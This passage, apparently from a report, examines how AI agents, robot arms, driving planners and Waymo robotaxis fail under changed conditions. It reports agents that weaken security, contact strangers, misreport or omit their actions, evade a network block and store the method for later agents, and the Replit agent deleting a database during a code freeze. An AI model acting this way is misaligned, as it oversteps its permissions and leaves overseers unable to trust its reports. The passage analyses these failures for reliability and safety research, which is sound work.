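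*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that agents that resist drift may lack *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction. An agent should resist a change of goal that comes from pressure or its own earlier text, but accept one from the person entitled to make it. A test that measures only how firmly an agent holds its goal would give a high score to an agent that ignored its owner.

### Harmful workarounds after ordinary errors

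An agent can keep the right goal and still do harm while pursuing it. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, measured how often this happens when an agent encounters an ordinary error and nobody is attacking it. They ran each agent in a container, a separate software environment from which it could still reach most of the internet. They simulated seven errors, including a missing file, a missing software package, a refused permission, a web page that no longer exists and a site that limits the number of requests. They also ran the same tasks without the errors for comparison.

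The main study tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with four harnesses. They ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and included Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. A small pilot also tested Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers counted 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as searching unrelated files, contacting strangers, weakening security settings, disclosing private data and misreporting results.

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method flagged only three behaviours, one of them above low severity. The errors therefore explain nearly all of the difference. The 65% includes some actions that an agent planned or attempted but did not complete. It also covers only runs with an error, so the rate in everyday use depends on how often errors occur.

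The harness made a large difference. The table shows what happened when GPT-5 received a "page not found" error, with 120 runs for each harness.

| Harness | Searched the web far beyond the task | Contacted a third party | Made a false or unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI Codex | 18 | 40 | 80 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 83 | 65 | 2 |
| Magentic-One | 49 | 8 | 1 |

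The email tool only simulated sending, so its messages reached nobody. But the same model made false claims in two thirds of runs with one harness and hardly ever with the others, so a safety test of a model alone is weak evidence of how safe a product using it will be.

Agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully. A person who reads only the report cannot undo a change it omits, and may approve the same method next time.

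Greater ability did not solve the problem. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common in larger or newer models. Most of these take skill, such as getting round a block on remote access. Jha and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because they ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. More reasoning effort did not reduce the rate either, although it had helped GPT-5.4-mini complete AGNI's changed tasks.

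In one run from the Claude pilot, the user asked for an analysis of a file that had never existed, at a web address that returned "not found". The agent discovered that the network was blocking certain sites, stopped, and recorded what it had found. But it was running in a mode that restarts an agent until it reaches its goal. After the restart, the agent found ways round the block and wrote instructions for doing so into a memory that later agents would read. It did not mention this in its final answer. The agent was right to stop and report at first, but the product's design overrode that decision.

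### Permission that nobody stated

An agent may lack the facts it needs to tell a clever workaround from a harmful one. AGNI counts restoring write access to a read-only folder as a success, while *Agent Meltdowns* counts changing access controls to get past a refused permission as unsafe. The commands could be identical, and the folder looks the same whether or not somebody restricted it on purpose.

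Jha and colleagues gave several of their agents full access to the file system because they believe many people run these agents that way. The agents could therefore do things that users had neither approved nor forbidden, and the researchers had to judge which of these were unsafe. Their automated labels matched experts' labels 96.5% of the time, and a second model agreed with the first 82% of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour. The judgements are fairly consistent, but some users would have welcomed a few of the actions the researchers counted as failures.

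In the best-known case from real use, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, an explicit instruction to change nothing. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had declared the freeze while building an application with the agent. Jha and colleagues cite his account, *Replit Goes Rogue During a Code Freeze and Deletes Our Entire Database*, as an example of harm from agents in use.

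The trigger for the deletion is less certain. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". If so, an ordinary anomaly led to a destructive action, much as in the experiments. But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model produces a plausible account whether or not it has access to the real cause. The agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, since he later restored it.

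The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating development databases from those that serve customers. Separating them is a stronger safeguard than a better-worded instruction because it works even when the agent misreads the situation.

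### How far an agent should persist

Under Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). The code ranks above the policies of the company that deploys the model, which rank above the user's preferences. A model must also accept interruption and shutdown. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models may not expand the goals that operators give them, and any agent to which they delegate work must keep limits at least as strict.

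Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft, so there is no evidence of how models trained on it behave. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that a revised version is due towards the end of 2026 and will guide development from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

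Agents need persistence because obstacles are common and most are harmless. An agent that gives up at every refused request is of little use. GPT-4o mini, for example, abandoned some of Gupta's GitLab tasks over limits that lasted a few seconds. Jha and colleagues found that runs with unsafe behaviour took more steps than other runs, and considered stopping any agent that exceeds a set number of steps. Their preliminary analysis suggests that this would prevent some harm but leave many more tasks unfinished. Stopping can also do damage directly. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems, neither of them usable.

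The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Microsoft's rule applies when success would break the code, so a model need not stop because a server is slow. In the hard cases, the agent doesn't know whether a workaround is allowed, and it can either go ahead or ask the owner.

Let p be the probability that the owner would forbid the workaround, H the harm if the agent uses it anyway, and c the cost of asking, all measured in minutes of the owner's time. If the workaround is allowed, the agent completes the task either way. The only differences are the possible harm and the cost of asking, so going ahead is better when

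pH < c.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner made a folder read-only on purpose, and that asking takes 10 minutes. If a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix, the expected harm is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If a wrong guess could destroy the only copy of a database, a loss equivalent to 10,000 minutes, the expected harm is 500 minutes, so the agent should ask.

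Owners can reduce both p and H in advance. A stated permission, such as "you may change settings in this folder but nowhere else", brings p close to zero inside the folder. Outside the folder, the calculation no longer applies, because the prohibition is now part of the objective and the agent should not weigh it against the benefits. A backup lowers H. If the owner can restore the database in an hour, the expected harm falls from 500 minutes to 3, and the agent no longer has to interrupt anybody.

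Some actions cannot be undone, though. Restoring a backup brings back deleted records but cannot recall an email or make a disclosed password secret again. In the tests with GPT-5, unauthorised contact with third parties was among the most common behaviours, with 192 cases. It makes sense to let agents edit files freely in a copy of the system and require approval for anything that leaves it. According to Hennis, Microsoft's draft similarly expects models to have the minimum access they need and to show a person any operation with lasting effects before running it.

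The inequality has two weaknesses as a rule for agents. The agent has to estimate p itself, so it will go ahead with a harmful workaround if it wrongly thinks the workaround is harmless. And when the owner is unreachable, c becomes so large that the rule would permit almost anything. Owners therefore need to set an upper limit on H that applies no matter how long an answer takes, and the system should enforce that limit by withholding access, as Replit did after the deletion.

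### When the instruction is out of date

Sometimes a change leaves the agent able to follow its instruction but removes the reason for it. Suppose somebody tells the parcel robot to take a contract to room 214 for Ms Rao to sign by noon. The robot reaches the room but finds it empty, with a note on the door saying that Ms Rao's team has moved to another building.

A robot that follows the instruction literally leaves a confidential contract on the floor of an empty room and records a successful delivery. If it guesses the purpose instead, it might carry the contract across town or hand it to a colleague who has no right to see it. Either guess could be right, but the sender may prefer to email a copy, choose another signatory or cancel the contract. The robot should keep the parcel safe, tell the sender what it found and offer the options it can see. Meanwhile, it can take steps that commit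 nobody to anything, such as checking whether the other building is open.

The note on the door is useful evidence about where Ms Rao is, but the person who wrote it has no authority over the robot. If it had read "leave all parcels with reception", the robot should have passed this on to the sender instead of obeying it. Microsoft's draft applies the same principle to software. Hennis explains that web pages, files, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. An agent can therefore learn from a web page that a service has closed without having to use the replacement named there.

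Adaptation tests such as AGNI exclude this kind of change by design, since they keep the instruction and the grader fixed and guarantee that a solution exists. Training only on such tasks could teach an agent that every task can be completed. Some of the tasks in *Agent Meltdowns* had no legitimate solution because the file the user wanted did not exist, and the best an agent could do was report this quickly and accurately. Just as Lv and colleagues' agents needed examples of refusal, agents may need examples in which the right response to a change is to ask whether the task still makes sense.

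The person who gives the instruction can make this easier by including its purpose and an expiry date. A robot told to "take this to room 214 so that Ms Rao can sign it by noon" can recognise that an empty room defeats the purpose, but one told only to "take this to room 214" cannot. An expiry date helps when there is no visible sign of change. Microsoft's draft requires an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work, after which a model may not continue or restart without new authorisation. An agent authorised to reorder printer paper every month for a year would then have to ask again when the year ended, even if every order had arrived on time and nobody had told it that the office was closing.

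## Why test scores overstate reliability in use

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, holds most conditions fixed so that every system faces the same problem and other researchers can repeat the result. The tools work and keep their names, a database returns its fields in the same format every time, and each request comes in a single wording. The refund rules never change, and instructions seldom go out of date. In many driving tests, the other cars follow recorded paths whatever the tested car does. All of these conditions vary in use, so a system may not perform as well as it did in the benchmark.

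### How the mix of conditions affects success

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of tasks in nominal conditions and 55% in changed ones. This 40-point gap is somewhat wider than AGNI's average adaptation gap of 31 points on Endless Terminals. If changed conditions make up 1% of the test and 15% of real use, the success rates are:

- in the test, 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 55% = 94.6%;
- in use, 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 55% = 89.0%.

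A drop in the success rate from 94.6% to 89% doubles the failure rate, from 5.4% to 11%. If a job requires ten such tasks to all succeed, the chance of completing it falls from about 57% (0.946¹⁰) to 31% (0.89¹⁰).

The last calculation assumes that each task meets changed conditions independently of the others. But if a renamed tool stays renamed all day, every task that day meets the changed conditions. The agent then completes a ten-task job 60% of the time on an ordinary day and 0.3% of the time on a changed one. The average is 51%, which is better than 31%, but the agent is almost useless for the job on changed days.

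Testers can correct for an unrepresentative mix of test conditions by measuring the success rate for each kind of condition separately and weighting it by how often that kind occurs in use. They can't do this with a benchmark that reports only one overall score.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

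| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when formats change and when users reword their requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
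| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same each time.

Accuracy alone does not measure how consistently an agent solves the same task. One agent might always solve the same 80% of tasks, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task. Both have 80% accuracy, but the first would solve 80% of tasks five times in a row and the second only 33%. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

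Two of the robustness metrics are ratios, with a maximum of 1:

- fault robustness = accuracy with injected tool faults ÷ ordinary accuracy;
- environment robustness = accuracy with changed formats and interfaces ÷ ordinary accuracy.

An agent that drops from 80% to 76% therefore scores 0.95. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents average 0.97 for faults and 0.95 for environmental changes, with lowest scores of 0.81 and 0.82. The average was lower, at 0.86, when the request was reworded. AGNI's average results on Endless Terminals would give about 0.63 on the same scale.

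The high fault scores also seem to conflict with *When Tools Fail*, in which a temporary error with a clear message cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77% to 49%. Much of the difference is probably because the Princeton test was easier. Its software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. An error therefore reaches the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

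The environmental changes were mild too. In one τ-bench example, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and the whole reply is wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. The agent still receives the same information, along with the new names of any tool settings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test database migrations, new versions of a service or changing document layouts. A test of this kind also does not cover changes in meaning, such as a lower refund limit or a price that no longer includes tax. A score near 1 shows that an agent does not depend on formatting, which is a small part of adapting to a changed environment.

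### Why reliability rose less than accuracy

Princeton's online results allow a comparison of older and newer models. The τ-bench column comes from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA column from *Provider: Google*. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

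| | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% → 79.5% | 52.5% → 79.2% |
| Consistency | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Predictability | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.78 → 0.84 |

Part of the explanation is that robustness started near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. For the GPT models, the error rate fell by 48% and the distance between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by a similar 42%. The difference is real for the Gemini models, whose error rate fell by 56% while their distance from perfect reliability fell by only 27%.

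Two declines held the newer Gemini model back in Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*. The order of its actions became less consistent, falling from 0.71 to 0.61, although the consistency of its outcomes rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the probability that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.75 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. They also suspect that developers have trained models for calibration and safety but not yet for consistency.

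These metrics deliberately leave out accuracy, so the overall score does not measure reliability in the sense of consistently meeting an objective. One agent answered only 25.7% of the GAIA questions correctly but had the same overall score, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2% correctly, so anyone choosing an agent needs both the accuracy and the overall score.

The Princeton team also found a simpler reason for inflated scores. Its test software had left the GAIA answers in a folder that agents could read, and many agents went directly to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before producing its final results.

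### Robot arms in altered scenes

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It tests *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, often too slightly for a person to see.

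*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the scenes and tested ten models. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four models that did almost equally well on the original tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Same model, no wrist camera | π₀ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
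| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |

The wrist camera seems to add less than 2 percentage points to the score on the original tasks, but it adds 43 when the main camera moves. An engineer who relied on the standard score might remove the wrist camera to save money.

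Even a good score under a change can be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions mainly because it ignored the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where it had learned to fetch alphabet soup, it usually reached for the soup, and its success rate fell almost to zero.

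In the *LIBERO-PRO* experiments, models similarly reached for the place where an object had been during training even after the researchers had removed the object, and carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. Two of the three models failed every time once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. The newest, π₀.₅, still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units.

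Later models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds on 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. It succeeds on 96.2% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks in which the arm starts in a different pose, but moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. The gap is now about 10 points, but the model still fails almost seven times as often on LIBERO-Plus as on the original tasks.

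### Driving in new places

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested motion planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses a path once other software has located the road and its users. The planners had been trained or tuned on nuPlan, a collection of driving data from North America and Singapore. The researchers converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 new scenarios, many of them crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. In a separate test on the familiar roads, they added random errors lasting about half a second to the steering and acceleration, as a crosswind might cause. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort.

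| Planner | How it works | Familiar cities | New cities | Familiar cities, strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |

The top three planners scored within about one point of each other on familiar roads but up to 36 points apart in the new cities. The imitation planners drifted most, as Ross and Bagnell's analysis of compounding errors would predict. In one run, Diffusion Planner gradually slid out of its lane into oncoming traffic. CaRL's training had included recovering from its own mistakes, but its training reward also closely matched the benchmark's scoring rules, which may account for part of its lead.

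A system's score depends heavily on how the test is set up. PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when the other cars could react to it instead of following their recorded paths. The researchers also had to loosen several safety limits, because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original ones. A single score also combines different kinds of failure. PDM-Closed avoided causing a collision as often as CaRL did, but it covered only half the distance the human drivers did, while CaRL covered 83%.

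In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) looked at which changes matter. They trained policies to drive from camera images on rural roads on dry summer days, then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or type of other road user. A policy that learned from these images alone completed 100% of test drives in its original conditions, 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. Policies that used image features from large pretrained models stayed near or above 82% throughout.

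Averages also hide large differences between conditions. The best policy, which used features from BLIP-2, completed 89% of drives on average after one change. It completed 98% in spring and 92% at night, but only 61% in a city. Changes combine unpredictably, too. If the effects of city and night added up, the policy would have completed about 53% of drives in a city at night, but it completed 85%, perhaps because street lighting makes edges easier to see. Across all the policies, changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut performance by 81%. Testing one factor at a time would miss both effects. Even this coarse set of conditions has 96 combinations.

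Each test drive lasted less than seven seconds, so these figures are weak evidence about the chance of completing a whole trip. BLIP-2 also needed about 2.4 seconds for each decision, a delay that works in a simulator but is too long for real traffic.

### What a test without failures proves

Statisticians call the 3/n limit from the cracked-bridge example the *rule of three*. A system with failure probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. To show that a serious failure happens on fewer than one trip in a million, a company needs about three million trips without one.

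The 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If three of the 300 trials (1%) took place in changed conditions, a system that fails 63% of the time in those conditions would still pass all three about one time in twenty. If such conditions make up 15% of real use, they alone could cause failures in 9.5% of tasks, well above the 1% limit. The trials set no limit on the failure rate in conditions that never occurred in the test.

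The trials must also be independent. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 results, but the repeats measure variation between runs, and the test still covers only 26 situations. More trials in rare conditions help if testers weight the results by how often those conditions occur. This works for night driving or known software faults, but not for a change that nobody has listed.

### Searching for conditions nobody listed

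In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. *Chaos engineering* does this in a service that people are using. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers. Engineers first define normal operation, such as the number of films that start each second, then predict that it will continue during a particular fault. They begin with a small part of the service and stop if customers notice. Engineers choose the fault but don't have to foresee its effects, so they can discover dependencies that nobody wrote down. A robot that might injure somebody has to be tested on a closed track or in a simulator instead, where fewer of the real dependencies exist.

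ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. They look for unknown hazards through long road tests, varied simulations and analysis of past incidents. They can show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not that they have found every hazard.

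The rate at which new kinds of events appear gives some idea of how much is still missing from the record. If a fleet has recorded 2,000 unusual events and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is roughly 40/2,000, or 2%. This method, the Good–Turing estimate, assumes that the fleet continues to drive in similar conditions. It does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

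Developers can combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. A good safety case states its assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them and operators can notice when one no longer holds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a similar document for reliability. It sets out what counts as a failure, the conditions of use, the evidence, and what should trigger new tests. They stress that the evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. A software agent that passed its tests in March may need to repeat some of them in April because another company updated a tool it uses.

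Monitoring a system after release shows how it performs in conditions that the tests left out. Some hazards become apparent only on public roads, as Waymo's recalls in the next section illustrate. Operators need to record how much the system was used as well as how often it failed. Ten incidents in June represent a higher rate than five in January only if the fleet drove less than twice as far in June. Pan and colleagues note that public reports of AI incidents rarely include usage figures, so readers usually can't calculate failure rates from them.

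### Whether artificial changes are a fair test

Critics can object that researchers invent many of these changes and choose ones that cause trouble. A factory robot with a camera bolted to the wall may never see its scene from another angle, so π₀'s fall from 94% to 16% does not predict how well π₀ would perform there. Canevaro and colleagues say that their steering errors are a standard stress test and do not reproduce the faults of any particular vehicle.

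As the objection says, these results, like AGNI's adaptation gap, do not show how often a system will fail in use, but they do show what its strategy depends on. The fall in π₀'s score shows that it depends on the camera's position, so the factory's owner can ask how often somebody knocks or replaces the camera. Multiplying that frequency by the measured drop gives an estimate for this factory, as in the calculation with 1% and 15%. The original benchmark is no more neutral, because relying on it amounts to assuming that the camera never moves.

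Good results on artificial changes should be treated with more caution than bad ones. A large drop in score proves that the system has a weakness, but a small drop may only mean that the developers trained it on the same kinds of change. Testers can guard against this by keeping some kinds of change secret until the system is finished, and by adding new kinds based on incidents that occur in use.

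## A year of unexpected road conditions for Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has had many such incidents. Between December 2025 and December 2026, its driverless cars encountered a blackout, floodwater, holiday gridlock, roadworks and police officers directing traffic. Some cars failed to recognise the new condition. Others recognised it but prioritised the wrong thing, waited for human help that came too late, or used a fallback that made the situation worse.

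The best evidence comes from the recall reports that manufacturers file with the regulator NHTSA when they find a safety defect. Waymo wrote its own reports, so they give the company's view of the causes. It owns all the cars and usually fixes them with a software update, so a recall seldom takes them off the road.

### A blackout and a fireworks show

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation before it crosses. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some held up traffic while they waited. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park,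 and returned them to their depots in waves.

The cars recognised the dark traffic signals and had a suitable rule for them, so human support failed first. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The city-wide outage caused the surge of simultaneous requests described in the earlier calculation about fleet support.

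The fallback then made the congestion worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that cars appeared to stop in intersections and live traffic lanes, and that some robotaxis blocked others. Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. He adds that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately.

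Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks. It would not help with gridlock from other causes.

San Francisco had gridlock of that kind on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic and that several ran out of battery, so crews had to tow them. An electric robotaxi's computers and sensors use power even when the car is stopped, so waiting is a reasonable fallback for a few minutes but not for hours. The show was scheduled in advance, so Waymo could have kept cars with little charge out of the area.

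At least two cars also drove over lit fireworks in the road that weekend, and one caught fire. Either the software did not recognise a burning firework or it did not treat one as something to avoid. These causes need different fixes, and news reports don't contain enough detail to tell which was responsible.

### School buses

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation:

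1. The software already had a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, the software of a car waiting at a school bus could calculate that the car was blocking the bus.
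4. The car then moved off to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The car had recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly, so the failure was in how it set priorities. Waymo had changed one part of its software, and an older part that relied on it began to cause harm, even though the buses themselves had not changed. Testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem.

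Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after the rate of such incidents rose. They updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. At that time Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The update does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

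Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The later incidents may have a different cause, and the public version of NHTSA's document hides their total number. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Because that period includes several months of school, the lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but police do not cite every violation.

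### Deep water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down is enough for a large puddle, but it was too weak a fallback here because a car that enters deep water can lose control.

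On the same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

Narrowing the domain is quick because engineers can do it before they know how to correct the driving software. However, it protects a car only from predictable floods. A burst water main on a dry day could still expose a car with uncorrected software to a flooded road.

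Flooding caused further trouble in November. *Waymo Doesn't Do Freeways, Can't Drive In The Rain* (Binkowski, 2026) links to an Engadget report that Waymo had paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets. This suggests that the wider problem of judging water remained, although the incident alone does not prove that the interim limits failed, because the recall concerned faster roads.

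### Closed freeway lanes

The industry expected automated cars to meet fewer surprises on freeways than in cities because freeways have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic (Planetizen, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026). Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025 and eventually allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

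During roadworks, a car can no longer assume that every lane on the map is open, which is one of the assumptions that make a freeway simple. The table shows how often Waymo's cars entered closed sections in 2026 and how the company responded.

| Date | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of and responded to closures |
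| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes eight times | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide after California had banned them |

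The details for April and May come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the April entries, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In May, according to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Errors of priority are hard to correct because the right order depends on the situation. For example, the software might give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest. If the penalty is 10 points for staying behind a slow lorry and 6 for crossing a line of cones, the car will drive into the roadworks. Engineers can keep it in its lane by raising the penalty for cones to 20. But if a lorry overturns ahead and the penalty for hitting it is only 15, the car will hit the lorry instead of swerving into an empty closed lane. The engineers must therefore raise that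 penalty too, and test every further change against all the other hazards.

Besides changing priorities, Waymo's June update improved how cars recognize construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one, which gives some protection even when recognition is uncertain. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separate operational changes helped the company identify planned roadworks and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered them. All 3,871 recalled vehicles that could drive without a human had the new software by 29 June. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of passenger trips on 29 July.

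The entries in October and November show that these changes were not enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the new recall filing, which describes eight entries, an update on 6 November, and three more entries a few days later. However, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles dated three entries near Burlingame to 5 November. If these were the same three entries and the state's date is right, they happened before the latest update, so they would be evidence against the June remedy but not against the update.

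In another incident, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, calling this an "imminent hazard to public safety". By 17 November, Waymo had paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets, though it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

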